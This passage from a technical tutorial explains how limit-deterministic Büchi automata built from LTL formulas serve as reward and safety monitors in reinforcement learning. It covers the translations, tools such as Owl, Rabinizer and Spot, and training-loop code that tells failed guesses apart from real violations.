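| waiting | initial | waiting | waiting | broken | to committed |
| broken | initial | broken | broken | broken | none |
| committed | accepting | failed | committed, accepting | failed | none |
| failed | accepting | failed | failed | failed | none |

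The jump represents a guess that every label from now on will be {goal}. It replaces the move from "waiting" to "committed" in the earlier automaton for FG goal. A wrong guess now leads to "failed" instead of ending the run.

Both "broken" and "failed" are dead states, but only "broken" always means that the trace violates φ, because a run enters it only when the agent enters the trap. A run can also enter "failed" when the agent leaves the goal after a premature jump, and in that case the trace can still satisfy φ.

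### Jumps as actions

In the product of an MDP with a deterministic automaton, the only choices are the environment's actions. With an LDBA, there is also the choice of when to jump, which *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) leaves to the agent. The product has an extra action ε_q̂ for every automaton state q̂ that is the target of a jump. This action is available in the product state (s, q) only if the automaton has a jump from q to q̂, and it leads to (s, q̂) with probability 1. The environment stays in s, and the automaton reads no label.

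An agent in the corridor can therefore go left, go right or, while the automaton is in "waiting", jump. Each jump target adds one action. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) describes a different encoding for general nondeterministic automata. The agent chooses an environment action and a number i, and the automaton moves to the i-th of its possible next states. This usually needs fewer actions than naming the next state, because i only has to go up to the largest number of possible next states for any one state and label.

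The right time to jump depends on the environment. Suppose the corridor's goal region has an icy outer cell and a dry inner cell, both labeled {goal}. From the outer cell, the agent reaches the inner cell with probability ½ and otherwise slides back to the start. It can stay in the inner cell forever. If the agent jumps in the outer cell, it has an accepting run with probability ½. If it waits to jump until it reaches the inner cell, it can try as often as it needs, so it succeeds with probability 1, which equals the true probability of satisfying φ with the best policy.

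### Why the best probability is preserved

Sickert and colleagues prove that the same holds for every finite MDP and every formula, provided that the LDBA comes from their translation. Their Theorem 3 states that

sup_σ P(the trace satisfies φ under σ in the MDP) = sup_σ′ P(the run reaches an accepting end component under σ′ in the product),

where sup denotes the highest value that policies can reach or approach. Once a run is in an accepting end component, the agent can stay there and take accepting transitions forever with probability 1.

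The left side is at least as large as the right, because an accepting run proves that its trace satisfies the formula. For the other direction, let σ be a best policy for the original MDP. Fixing σ turns the process into a Markov chain. With probability 1, this chain eventually enters a recurrent set, which it never leaves and whose states it each visits infinitely often. The policy σ′ on the product copies σ, stays in the initial component until the process enters a recurrent set, and then jumps. Two facts show that this delay does not lower the probability of acceptance.

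Waiting to jump is safe because the initial component tracks the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. If an earlier jump would have led to an accepting run, the rest of the trace can still be accepted from the initial component's current state.

Once the process is in a recurrent set, the correct guess is fixed. In the translation, each jump is a guess about which subformulas of the form Gα hold from then on, and for φ the relevant one is G goal. If some state c in the recurrent set has a positive probability of being followed by a violation of α, then there are n and p > 0 such that each visit to c leads to a violation within n steps with probability at least p. The process almost surely returns to c infinitely often, and the probability that it avoids a violation in k non-overlapping n-step windows starting at c is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. Therefore either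 Gα already holds with probability 1 from every state in the set, or the process almost surely violates α infinitely often.

For φ, the jump to "committed" is correct if every state in the recurrent set has the label {goal}. If some state lacks goal, the agent will leave the goal infinitely often, so the trace violates φ and jumping at any other time would have been no better.

The same argument applies to the four-cell grid. An LDBA for ((FG g₀) ∨ (FG g₁)) ∧ G ¬b has one jump for g₀ and another for g₁. The agent can choose "go", see where it lands and then take the jump that matches its cell, so the designer no longer has to choose between the two goals before training. Hahn and colleagues trained a learner on this grid with a four-state LDBA, and the learner found a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1.

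Theorem 3 guarantees that a good time to jump exists, but not that a learner will find it. The policy in the proof jumps when the process enters a recurrent set. An agent in training does not know the transition probabilities and keeps changing its policy, so it has to learn from experience which jumps were premature.

### Not every LDBA qualifies

The proof needs an automaton that lets the agent wait before choosing, and the four conditions in the definition do not guarantee this. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an automaton that accepts only the traces a, a, a, … and a, b, b, b, …. While reading the first a, it must choose between a state for the first trace and a state for the second. Everything after that choice is deterministic, so the automaton is an LDBA whose initial component has one state.

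In their example process, the first label is a, and the later labels are either all a or all b. One outcome has probability ⅔ and the other ⅓. Every trace is in the language, so the true probability of satisfaction is 1. On the product, the agent must guess the outcome before it occurs, so even guessing the likelier one gives a probability of only ⅔.

The property that this automaton lacks has two names. In 2018, Hahn and colleagues called an LDBA "suitable" if optimal control of its product with an MDP always gives a policy that maximizes the satisfaction probability in that MDP. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues extended the idea beyond LDBAs, calling an automaton "good for MDPs" if, for every finite MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run on the product equals the highest probability that the trace is in the automaton's language. Deterministic automata always have this property, and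 Kazemi and colleagues note that any requirement a Büchi automaton can express can also be expressed by one that is good for MDPs.

Schewe and colleagues give a procedure for testing whether an arbitrary automaton has the property, but it takes exponential time in the worst case. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general test is unlikely. In practice, the property comes from the translation. The LDBAs of Sickert and colleagues have it, as do those that Hahn, Li and colleagues build by tracking sets of states (*Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation*, 2013).

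A Büchi automaton from a general-purpose tool might not be good for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues generated 1,000 random LTL formulas and translated them with the default settings of Spot's `ltl2tgba`. For 315 formulas, a deterministic Büchi automaton was possible. For another 115, they proved that the automaton was good for MDPs by showing that it can imitate, step by step, an LDBA known to have this property. The proof failed for 501 formulas and ran out of time for 69.

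The published breakdown of the successful proofs is 103 by ordinary simulation, 11 by a stronger method and 1 by a stronger one still.

If the proof fails, the automaton may still have the property, but the user has no guarantee that it does. Using it in a product then risks an underestimate like those in the examples above, with no error message.

### Automata that may be easier to learn with

A good-for-MDPs automaton preserves the maximum probability of satisfying the formula, but the agent still has to learn which of the automaton's choices to make. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so if the automaton rarely accepts under random choices, the agent has few successes to learn from. Hahn and colleagues identify three helpful properties: few alternatives at each choice, few opportunities to choose prematurely, and the chance to recover from a wrong choice.

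A slim automaton has at most two next states for each state and label. It tracks the set S of states that the runs of an ordinary Büchi automaton could have reached, and the subset S′ that those runs reached through an accepting transition since the last reset. When S′ grows to equal S, the automaton takes an accepting transition and resets S′ to the empty set. The agent's only choice is whether to discard every run outside S′ at the next step, and discarding them also counts as an accepting transition. By contrast, the LDBAs of Hahn, Li and colleagues allow a jump to any nonempty subset of the reachable states, of which there are exponentially many.

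For FG goal, this construction makes the choice available only when the agent has seen two {goal} labels in a row. Hahn and colleagues tested the effect in an environment with five boxes of 12 chocolates, where each action removes one chocolate from a chosen box. The total must eventually become odd and stay odd, which the agent can achieve by emptying a box and then choosing it repeatedly while the total is odd. Until then, the total alternates between even and odd. A three-state LDBA allows a premature jump at every odd total, while the slim automaton, which has four states, allows a jump only after two odd totals in a row. With the same training settings, the agent reliably learned an optimal policy with the slim automaton but not with the smaller LDBA.

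In another test, a counter falls from 12 to 0, and the agent must identify which of five conditions will eventually hold forever. Four of them require the counter to stay above some value, so they look true at first and later fail. The paper prints the formula as a conjunction, but the counter cannot be both zero and above zero, so the formula must be a disjunction. The agent learned the optimal policy with a slim automaton of 275 states but failed with an LDBA of 7 states, so a smaller automaton is not always better for learning.

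Recovery from mistakes matters for formulas such as (FG x) ∨ (GF y). A typical LDBA makes the agent commit permanently to one half of the formula, while Hahn and colleagues built by hand an automaton that lets it try FG x again after a failure. They compared this automaton with an LDBA and a slim automaton on a cart that must balance a pole, and the learning curves differed. The evidence is thin, because the curves average three runs and the smaller environments were designed to show the effects. Hahn and colleagues also had no general method for building automata that allow recovery.

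A 0/1 probabilistic automaton picks its next state at random, so the agent doesn't have to choose it and keeps its original set of actions. The automaton accepts each trace with probability either 0 or 1. Weinhuber and colleagues prove that such automata also preserve the best probability in the product.

### When a safety monitor is enough

None of this helps to detect a bad prefix. Without its jump, the initial component of the LDBA for φ consists of "waiting" and "broken", and it moves to "broken" at the first label that contains trap. This is the deterministic monitor for G ¬trap from the previous section, with a dead state in place of the missing transition. It raises alarms at the same steps as the full LDBA, but the agent has no extra action to learn and there are no failed guesses to separate from violations.

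The LDBAs of Sickert and colleagues contain a violation monitor for any formula, because their initial component uses formula progression and has a dead state for "false". The translation simplifies formulas using only propositional logic, so for a formula such as G ¬a ∧ F a, the monitor may reach the dead state late or never.

If the agent already receives task reward for reaching the goal and staying there, and the designer only wants to count entries into the trap, the deterministic safety monitor is the better choice. An LDBA is worth using when the same automaton must also guide the agent towards FG goal.

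## Building the automaton from a formula

A program can derive the four-state LDBA for φ from the formula alone. In the translation by Sickert and colleagues, each state of the initial component is the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. A jump replaces parts of this formula with a guess, and the accepting component checks the guess deterministically.

### The after function

The translation starts from a formula in negation normal form, where negations appear only directly before atomic propositions. The formula φ already has this form. In other formulas, the program pushes negations inwards, so that ¬Fα becomes G¬α, ¬Gα becomes F¬α, and ¬(α U β) becomes (¬β U (¬α ∧ ¬β)) ∨ G¬β.

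The after function takes a formula α and a label ν and returns af(α, ν), the formula that the remaining labels must satisfy. It is the same formula progression that Amjad and colleagues proved correct.

| Formula | What remains after the label ν |
|---|---|
| true or false | the same formula |
| a | true if ν contains a, otherwise false |
| ¬a | false if ν contains a, otherwise true |
| α ∧ β | af(α, ν) ∧ af(β, ν) |
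| α ∨ β | af(α, ν) ∨ af(β, ν) |
| X α | α |
| G α | af(α, ν) ∧ G α |
| F α | af(α, ν) ∨ F α |
| α U β | af(β, ν) ∨ (af(α, ν) ∧ α U β) |

For a longer finite trace, the program applies the function one label at a time. If a trace consists of a finite part u followed by an infinite part v, it satisfies α exactly when v satisfies af(α, u).

A label containing green rewrites the formula ¬road U green to true, the label {road} rewrites it to false, and ∅ leaves it unchanged. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) uses the same rule for weak until, so rewriting alone cannot distinguish ¬road U green from ¬road W green. If the agent waits forever at a light that never turns green, both formulas stay unchanged. The acceptance condition therefore has to distinguish them. For the until formula, the rewriting must eventually reach true, while for the weak-until formula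 it only has to never reach false.

### The initial component for φ

Applied to the two halves of φ, the rules give

af(G ¬trap, ν) = af(¬trap, ν) ∧ G ¬trap

af(FG goal, ν) = (af(goal, ν) ∧ G goal) ∨ FG goal.

If ν contains trap, the first line is false, and so is the whole conjunction. If ν is ∅, the bracket in the second line becomes false and the result is φ again. The label {goal} produces a new formula, φ′ = (G goal ∨ FG goal) ∧ G ¬trap. Applying the rules to φ′ produces no new formulas, so the initial component has three states.

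| State | After ∅ | After {goal} | After any label with trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | φ | φ′ | false |
| φ′ | φ | φ′ | false |
| false | false | false | false |

φ′ means the same as φ, because a trace that satisfies G goal also satisfies FG goal. The program keeps them apart because it compares formulas only by propositional equivalence. This test treats every temporal subformula that is not inside another one as a variable with no internal structure. With x for G goal, y for FG goal and z for G ¬trap, φ is y ∧ z and φ′ is (x ∨ y) ∧ z, and propositional logic does not make these equal.

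A test for full LTL equivalence would merge more states but is much harder to compute. The simpler test is enough to keep the automaton finite, because rewriting only recombines temporal subformulas and propositions from the original formula. There are finitely many of these, and treating them as variables gives only finitely many different combinations.

One of the optimisations by Sickert and colleagues removes the duplicate by unfolding the temporal operators before comparing states. FG goal becomes FG goal ∨ G goal, and φ and φ′ then coincide. The two remaining states are "waiting", which stands for φ, and "broken", which stands for false.

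### What a jump guesses

A G-subformula is a part of the formula that begins with G. The formula φ has two, G goal and G ¬trap. To jump from a state with formula χ, a run picks a set K of G-subformulas and guesses that all of them hold from now on. It also guesses that χ holds even if no other G-subformula ever becomes true. The program writes the second guess as χ[K], which is χ with every G-subformula in K replaced by true and every other one by false.

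For φ there are four possible guesses, and only one of them can succeed.

| Guess K | φ[K] | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| no G-subformula | F false ∧ false | false |
| G goal | F true ∧ false | false |
| G ¬trap | F false ∧ true | false |
| G goal and G ¬trap | F true ∧ true | true |

The optimised translation creates only the jumps that can succeed, so "waiting" has a single jump. This works only if the implementation simplifies F false to false. A program that relies on propositional equivalence alone would treat F false as another variable and create an extra jump to a state from which no run can accept.

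Negation normal form ensures that replacing a subformula with false can make χ harder to satisfy but never easier, so if the formulas in K hold and χ[K] holds, then χ holds too. Conversely, every trace that satisfies the formula has a successful guess, in which K is the set of G-subformulas that hold from some point on and the run jumps once all of them hold.

The timing of the jump matters for nested formulas such as G(road ∨ G dock), which requires the agent to stay on the road until it docks for good. If K contains only the outer formula, the inner one becomes false and the accepting component checks G road. If K contains both, the outer formula becomes trivially true and the component checks only G dock. An agent that drives on the road for five steps and then docks forever has an accepting run only if it jumps with both formulas in K once it has left the road.

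### Checking the guess

After a jump, the accepting component has to check χ[K] and every formula in K. It uses a separate deterministic monitor for each.

The auxiliary monitor for χ[K] repeatedly applies the after function. Because χ[K] contains no G, the function reduces it to true after finitely many labels on any trace that satisfies it. For φ, χ[K] is true from the start. For the state G(a ∨ F b) ∧ F b, with G(a ∨ F b) in K, χ[K] is F b, so the monitor reaches true when b occurs.

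Each formula Gψ in K gets a G-monitor. If ψ contains other G-subformulas, the program first replaces them with true or false according to the guess, so ψ no longer contains G. Since Gψ requires ψ at every step, each new label adds another obligation to satisfy ψ. The monitor cannot wait for the conjunction of all open obligations to become true, because that may never happen even when Gψ holds. For example, if the formula is G X b and b always holds, each step satisfies the previous obligation but adds a new one.

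Sickert and colleagues therefore keep a pair of formulas, the current obligation and the postponed obligations. The monitor starts with the pair (ψ, true) and does the following at each label:

1. Apply the after function to both formulas.
2. If the current obligation has become true, take an accepting transition. What remains of the postponed obligations, together with a new copy of ψ, becomes the current obligation, and the postponed part goes back to true.
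3. Otherwise, keep what remains of the current obligation and add a new copy of ψ to the postponed part.

For G X b on the trace where b always holds, this gives an accepting transition at every second label.

The paper's example is G(a ∨ F b). If a means "no request at this step" and b means "response", this is the familiar requirement G(request → F response). The monitor has three states, here called "clear", "open" and "queued", and starts in "clear".

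| State | Current obligation | Postponed | Response | No request, no response | Request, no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | a ∨ F b | true | clear, accepting | clear, accepting | open |
| open | F b | a ∨ F b | clear, accepting | open | queued |
| queued | F b | F b | clear, accepting | queued | queued |

Suppose the monitor reads a request, a quiet step, a second request and then a response. It moves to "open", stays there, moves to "queued" and returns to "clear" with an accepting transition. If the response never arrives, the monitor stays in "queued" forever and takes no more accepting transitions. "Queued" is not a dead state, because a response could always arrive at the next step.

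"Open" and "queued" behave the same way on later labels, and another optimisation merges them. The program can drop the postponed obligation if the current one implies it. F b implies both a ∨ F b and F b, so both states become (F b, true), which leaves a two-state monitor.

If ψ fails at some step, the corresponding obligation eventually becomes part of the current one. The current obligation can then never become true, and the monitor stops taking accepting transitions. If ψ holds at every step, each obligation becomes true after finitely many labels, and the monitor takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

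For φ, both G-monitors are small. The monitor for G goal starts in (goal, true) and takes an accepting loop while the labels contain goal. At the first label without goal, its current obligation becomes false and stays false. The monitor for G ¬trap works the same way, except that its obligation becomes false at the first label that contains trap. Their product is in the state "committed" until either obligation becomes false and in "failed" from then on, which completes the four-state automaton.

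The construction produces a generalized Büchi automaton, in which every G-subformula has its own set of accepting transitions. In the automaton for φ, the {goal} loop at "committed" belongs to both sets, so one set is enough.

The written definition does not specify which transitions belong to the set for a G-subformula that the guess leaves out, which matters to anyone coding the construction by hand. The set must include every transition on which the auxiliary monitor stays at true. Otherwise the automaton for c ∨ XG(a ∨ F b) would reject a trace that starts with {c} and continues with ∅ forever, although c alone satisfies the formula.

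### Finding the dead states

Sickert and colleagues prove that each state of the initial component accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula. A state in this component is therefore dead if and only if its formula is unsatisfiable. A program that checks only for the state "false" can miss other dead states.

The formula G a ∧ F ¬a is unsatisfiable, but rewriting it never produces false on a trace where a always holds, because each label containing a leaves both conjuncts unchanged. The only jump worth trying assumes that G a holds and uses the auxiliary monitor to check F ¬a. Any label without a makes the G-monitor fail, and any label with a leaves F ¬a unfulfilled, so no run takes an accepting transition.

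A graph search finds all dead states:

1. Treat the automaton as a graph whose edges are its transitions and its jumps.
2. Divide the graph into strongly connected sets, which are the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. Standard algorithms do this in time proportional to the size of the graph.
3. Mark every strongly connected set that contains an accepting transition between its own states. If the automaton has several sets of accepting transitions, the strongly connected set needs a transition from each.
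4. Follow the edges backwards from the marked states and mark every state that can reach them.
5. The states without a mark are dead.

In the automaton for φ, the search first marks "committed" because of its accepting loop, then "waiting", which can jump to "committed". "Broken" and "failed" remain unmarked. If the programmer omits the jumps in Step 1, the search reports every initial state as dead, since all accepting transitions are in the accepting component.

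The search also removes the delay that weak simplification causes. After a bad prefix, the remaining formula is unsatisfiable no matter how the program writes it, so the initial component is already in a dead state and the alarm can come at the earliest possible label. For G a ∧ F ¬a, the initial state itself is dead, so the designer learns before training that no policy can satisfy the requirement.

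If the designer assumes that the environment never produces certain labels, deleting the transitions for those labels before the search may reveal more dead states. The resulting alarms may be false if that assumption is wrong.

### What tools leave out of the file

The automaton a tool writes to a file often looks different from the one in the definition. Two of Sickert and colleagues' optimisations affect how a monitor should read it.

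The construction deletes rejecting sinks, which are states that a run cannot leave and from which no accepting transition is reachable. It also deletes the transitions into these states, so a missing transition means that the run has entered a dead state. The construction replaces each jump by giving its source state copies of the transitions that leave its target, which makes the jump an ordinary nondeterministic choice.

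With both changes, the LDBA for φ has two states. Written by hand in the Hanoi Omega-Automata (HOA) format, a standard text format for automata on infinite sequences, it looks like this:

```
HOA: v1
States: 2
Start: 0
AP: 2 "goal" "trap"
acc-name: Buchi
Acceptance: 1 Inf(0)
--BODY--
State: 0 "waiting"
[!1] 0
[0&!1] 1
State: 1 "committed"
[0&!1] 1 {0}
--END--
```

The numbers in square brackets stand for propositions, with 0 for goal and 1 for trap, and the number after the bracket is the next state. The mark `{0}` makes a transition accepting. At "waiting", the label {goal} matches two lines, and the agent's choice between them replaces the jump. The agent has this choice only when the label is {goal}, so it can no longer commit just before a label that would immediately prove its guess wrong.

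Neither state has a transition for a label containing trap, and "committed" has none for ∅. To complete the automaton for use as a violation monitor, the loader should add one sink for each component. Many programs send all missing transitions to a single new sink, but this would combine "broken" with "failed", and the training code could not tell a violation from a failed guess.

It also has to identify which component each state belongs to. The formulas attached to the states, if the tool can print them, are a better guide than accepting transitions, because a run that has already jumped may pass through several states before its first accepting transition, for example while the auxiliary monitor waits for b. A missing transition from such a state does not prove a violation.

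### Guessing what recurs as well as what persists

Sickert's 2016 translation guesses only about G-subformulas, and needs the pairs of current and postponed obligations to check those guesses. Esparza and colleagues avoid these pairs by guessing two sets. M contains F- and U-subformulas that will hold infinitely often, and N contains G- and W-subformulas that will hold from some point on. They also handle weak until directly, so the program does not have to rewrite it with other operators first.

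The initial component is the same as before. At the jump, the accepting component starts three kinds of check:

1. The remaining formula must hold when the guess M is applied to it. This replaces an F-subformula with true if it is in M and with false if it is not. A U-subformula in M becomes weak until, since the guess already promises that its second half will occur, and any other U-subformula becomes false.
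2. Each formula in M must hold infinitely often when the guess N is applied to it. This replaces a G- or W-subformula in N with true. Outside N, G becomes false and W becomes U.
3. Each formula in N must hold at every step from now on when M is applied to it.

The checks on M and N rely on each other, but the reasoning isn't circular because each check uses the other guess only for smaller subformulas. The chain of assumptions therefore ends at formulas that need no guess.

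The after function makes all three kinds of check easy. Checks of the first and third kind fail only if the rewriting reaches false. For the second kind, the monitor rewrites a formula until it becomes true, then starts again with the next formula in M, returning to the first formula after the last.

For G(a ∨ F b), including F b in M leaves only the check that b occurs infinitely often. If M is empty, F b becomes false and the check is G a. In the request example, the agent has to decide whether responses will keep coming forever or requests have stopped for good. The 2016 translation needs one guess for the same formula, and on every satisfying trace that guess is correct from the first step. Before optimisation, the simpler checks therefore give the agent an additional choice to learn, which may be a disadvantage in reinforcement learning even if the automaton is no larger.

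Esparza and colleagues keep the initial component deterministic, which they say makes the automaton suitable for computing probabilities in the way Sickert and colleagues described.

### Requirements about the past

Some rules are easier to state by referring to the past. For example, an agent may enter a laboratory only if someone has unlocked it and nobody has locked it since. With the operator S ("since"), this is G(enter → (¬lock S unlock)), where α S β means that β held at some step up to now and α has held at every step after it. Future-only LTL can express the same requirements, but its formulas can be exponentially longer.

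*New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, October 2026) extends the two-guess construction to formulas with past operators. Earlier methods built a general nondeterministic Büchi automaton and then converted it. The new translation rewrites the formula directly and can wait to create each state until a run reaches it.

The after function discards each label after reading it, but evaluating a past operator may require that label later. Lidell and Piterman store the missing information in the operator itself. For example, when the label contains unlock, ¬lock S unlock changes into a weak version, which also holds if lock has been absent since the rewriting. If someone then locks the door, the weak version changes back to the strong one, and the agent may not enter until the next unlock.

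When a past operator contains future operators, the current label may not determine which version is correct. The rewritten formula then lists every combination as an alternative, together with the condition that would justify it. This keeps the initial component deterministic. After the jump, the checks restart repeatedly and would lose their history, so another automaton runs alongside them to track these conditions.

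Lidell and Piterman have not yet implemented the translation. They prove that the automaton accepts exactly the right traces and that its initial component is deterministic, but they give no counterpart to the theorem that the product with an MDP preserves the best probability. Until a tool exists, a designer can add a proposition such as "unlocked" to the labels and have the simulator update it.

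### Tools

Owl, a library for automata on infinite sequences, implements the translations of Esparza and colleagues, and the model checker MoChiBA uses it. Rabinizer 4 is a related set of command-line tools. According to *Rabinizer 4*, by Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, its program `ltl2ldgba` follows the 2016 construction and produces automata with several sets of accepting transitions. Another program, `ltl2ldba`, produces an LDBA with a single set. Both write HOA files.

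`ltl2ldba` omits the pairs of obligations when ψ is a safety or co-safety formula, which reduces the automaton for G(a ∨ XXX b) from 20 states to 8. It also has an option that makes the initial component nondeterministic and often much smaller, but this option is unsuitable for a monitor in a product with an MDP. Křetínský and colleagues warn that the resulting automaton can still be used to check whether a formula holds with probability 1, but not to compute other probabilities.

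TUM's *Rabinizer 4*, the tool's web page at the Technical University of Munich, explains how to draw an automaton with its formulas as state labels. The example there uses `ltl2dgra`, which builds a generalized Rabin automaton. The same pattern for φ and an LDBA would be

`bin/ltl2ldba --annotations "F G goal & G !trap" | autfilt --dot | dot -Tpng > phi.png`

The option `--annotations` adds the formulas as labels, which make it easier to see which states come before the jump and to compare a small automaton with a hand calculation. Spot's `autfilt` converts the HOA file for drawing.

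Spot's translator, `ltl2tgba`, implements neither LDBA construction but sometimes returns a limit-deterministic automaton anyway. According to Spot's *ltl2tgba*, the option `-b` requests a plain Büchi automaton with acceptance on transitions instead of the default generalized one. In Spot's *Common output options for automata*, the command `ltl2tgba -f GFa -f FGa -H1 --check` prints an HOA file for each of the two formulas, and the files' headers differ in several properties.

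| Property in the header | GFa | FGa |
|---|---|---|
| determinism | deterministic | semi-deterministic |
| acceptance | on transitions | on states |
| complete | listed | not listed |

"Semi-deterministic" is another name for limit-deterministic. The header for FGa does not list "complete", so a loader must handle missing transitions. It must also handle acceptance marks on states.

An automaton labeled "semi-deterministic" in its header is not necessarily good for MDPs. If Spot returns an automaton that is not semi-deterministic, or one that is not guaranteed to be good for MDPs, a designer can convert the Büchi automaton with a method by Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis. Sickert and colleagues note that the converted automaton also preserves the maximum probability of satisfying the formula, provided that the conversion makes the initial component deterministic.

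## Running the monitor in the training loop

Once the four-state LDBA for φ and the list of its dead states are loaded, monitoring adds a few lines to an ordinary training loop. Below, `delta` is the automaton's transition table, `label` is the labelling function L, and `q` is the current automaton state.

```
 1  for each episode:
 2      s = environment.reset()
 3      q = delta(q0, label(s))
 4      if q is dead: log a violation at the start
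 5      until the episode ends:
 6          a = policy(s, q)
 7          if a is a jump:
 8              s2 = s;  r = 0;  q2 = target(a)
 9          else:
10              s2, r = environment.step(a)
11              q2 = delta(q, label(s2))
12          signal = (q2 is dead) and (q is not dead)
13          learner.store(s, q, a, r, signal, s2, q2)
14          s = s2;  q = q2
```

The training loop tracks the product of the environment and the automaton without building it. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) point out that the agent only has to store the current automaton state and read one label per step. The loop stays the same even when the environment states are camera images and there are too many product states to list.

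The policy on line 6 needs `q` in a form it can use. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car whose observation includes a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the current automaton state and a 0 for every other. This works for one fixed automaton. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) train a single policy for many formulas and draw a new one for each episode, so a state number would mean something different each time. Their policy instead receives a description of a path through the automaton to acceptance. For each transition on the path, one Boolean formula describes the labels that take it and another describes the labels that would lead the run elsewhere. The program computes a new path whenever the automaton state changes.

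The policy must also account for when a jump is available. In "committed", for example, the program has to exclude the jump both when the agent chooses an action and when the learner looks for the best next action.

### Which label to read

Line 3 reads the label of the start state, and line 11 reads the label of each state the agent enters, so the automaton reads every label exactly once and without delay. Published definitions differ on which state's label the automaton reads at each transition. Hasanbeig and colleagues use the state the agent enters, while Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, use the state it leaves.

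In the loop above, the automaton has already read the current label when the agent decides whether to jump, so the guess covers the labels from the next state onwards. If the automaton instead reads the label of the state the agent is leaving, each alarm comes one step later and the guess also covers the current state. An agent just outside the goal, about to step in and stay, can safely jump in the loop above, but in the other version the automaton next reads the current state's label, ∅, and the guess fails at once. A policy that has learned when to jump in one implementation may therefore jump one step too early in another.

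### Failed guesses and real violations

The signal on line 12 has a serious flaw. Suppose the trace begins ∅, {goal}, {goal}, ∅, {goal}, and the agent jumps after the second label. The last column of the table shows a second copy of the automaton that reads the same labels but never jumps.

| Label read | Agent's run | Copy that never jumps |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | waiting | waiting |
| {goal} | waiting, then jump to committed | waiting |
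| {goal} | committed, by an accepting transition | waiting |
| ∅ | failed | waiting |
| {goal} | failed | waiting |

At the fourth label, the agent's run enters the dead state "failed" and the loop emits a signal. The agent guessed too early, but φ is not violated, because the agent could still stay at the goal from the fifth label on. If the fourth label were {trap}, the agent's run would also enter "failed", but the copy would move to "broken". So after a jump, the copy's state can be used to distinguish an early guess from a violation, but the agent's automaton state cannot.

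The current state of the agent's run can also hide a later violation. If the fifth label were {trap}, the loop would report nothing there, because the run is already dead. It would have reported a false violation at the fourth label and missed the real one at the fifth.

Shao prints a model of a small grid in which failed guesses and violations end in the same automaton state. The formula has the same form as φ, with a for the goal and c for the trap. The first nine cells of the top row have the label a. An agent that jumps there later reaches an unlabeled cell, and its automaton moves to state 2. An agent that enters the cell labeled c can jump before its automaton reads that label, and the automaton also ends in state 2. This does no harm in Shao, which needs only the satisfaction probability, but a count of visits to state 2 would mix failed guesses with violations.

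The remedy is to store the copy's state `v` next to `q`. At the start of each episode, `v` gets the same value as `q`. A jump leaves `v` unchanged, and an ordinary action updates it with the new label. Two tests replace line 12:

```
violation    = (v2 is dead) and (v is not dead)
failed_guess = (q2 is dead) and (q is not dead) and (v2 is not dead)
```

The copy is exact because it tracks the after function. After a finite trace u, it is in the state for af(φ, u), the formula that the remaining labels must satisfy. This state is therefore dead if and only if u is a bad prefix. In the example, the remaining formula after the fourth label is φ itself. A label with trap would have turned it into false. The copy can ignore jumps because they change neither the labels nor the remaining formula.

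This argument holds only if the initial component is deterministic and tracks the remaining formula, as it does in the translation by Sickert and colleagues. If the automaton comes from a file that has ordinary transitions in place of the jumps, the programmer must first find the dead states and then remove the transitions into the accepting component to get the copy.

Of the eight ways to combine four values of `q` with the copy's two, only five can occur:

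| Agent's run | Copy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | no jump yet |
| committed | waiting | the guess has held so far |
| failed | waiting | failed guess, violation still possible |
| failed | broken | violation after a jump |
| broken | broken | violation before a jump |

A live run with a dead copy is impossible, because an accepting continuation of the run would also satisfy φ. The code should stop with an error if this combination occurs. The policy also needs `v` as an input. In "failed", entering the trap causes a new violation if the copy is in "waiting" but not if it is in "broken", and `q` alone does not determine which of the two states the copy is in.

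After a failed guess, Hasanbeig and colleagues disregard the trace. The agent should earn no further reward for acceptance on it, but its steps should stay in the training data, because otherwise the learner would never see what a premature jump leads to. Setting `q` back to `v` so that the agent can try again is unsafe. An agent that steps in and out of the goal forever could jump at each visit, take an accepting transition, fail and start again. It would take infinitely many accepting transitions while violating FG goal.

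### Following every run at once

A program can also raise alarms without choosing a jump. It tracks the set of automaton states that some run could have reached, as Spot does when it makes a monitor deterministic. After each label, the program replaces every state in the set with its successors, adds the targets of all available jumps, deletes the dead states, and reports a violation if the set is empty.

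For φ, the set stays {waiting, committed} until the first label containing trap empties it. The method works for any Büchi automaton, including one whose initial component is nondeterministic, and needs only n bits of memory for an automaton with n states. With the LDBAs of Sickert and colleagues, it raises the same alarms as the single copy but takes more computation at each step.

The set cannot replace the agent's jump as a source of reward. On a trace that alternates between {goal} and ∅ forever, the set contains "committed" before every {goal}, so some run takes an accepting transition each time. But it is a different run each time, and none of these runs accepts. For FG goal, the agent must therefore still choose its own jump, with the copy or the set running alongside for the alarms.

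### One monitor or several

Zhang and colleagues run one monitor per rule and update every monitor at each environment step. The environment then returns the summed cost, along with diagnostic information for each rule so the designer can see which one the agent broke. Separate monitors also keep counting violations after the first. A single automaton for the conjunction of all the rules enters a dead state when the agent breaks any rule and stays there, so it cannot register later violations of the other rules.

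Separate monitors also take less memory. Ten monitors with three states each need 30 numbers in a one-hot encoding, while a single automaton for all ten rules could have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. However, the learner may still have to tell the same combinations of states apart.

Separate monitors can miss conflicts between rules, as they do for G ¬a ∧ F a. If the automaton for the whole conjunction is small enough, the program can run it as an additional monitor and use the separate ones for diagnosis.

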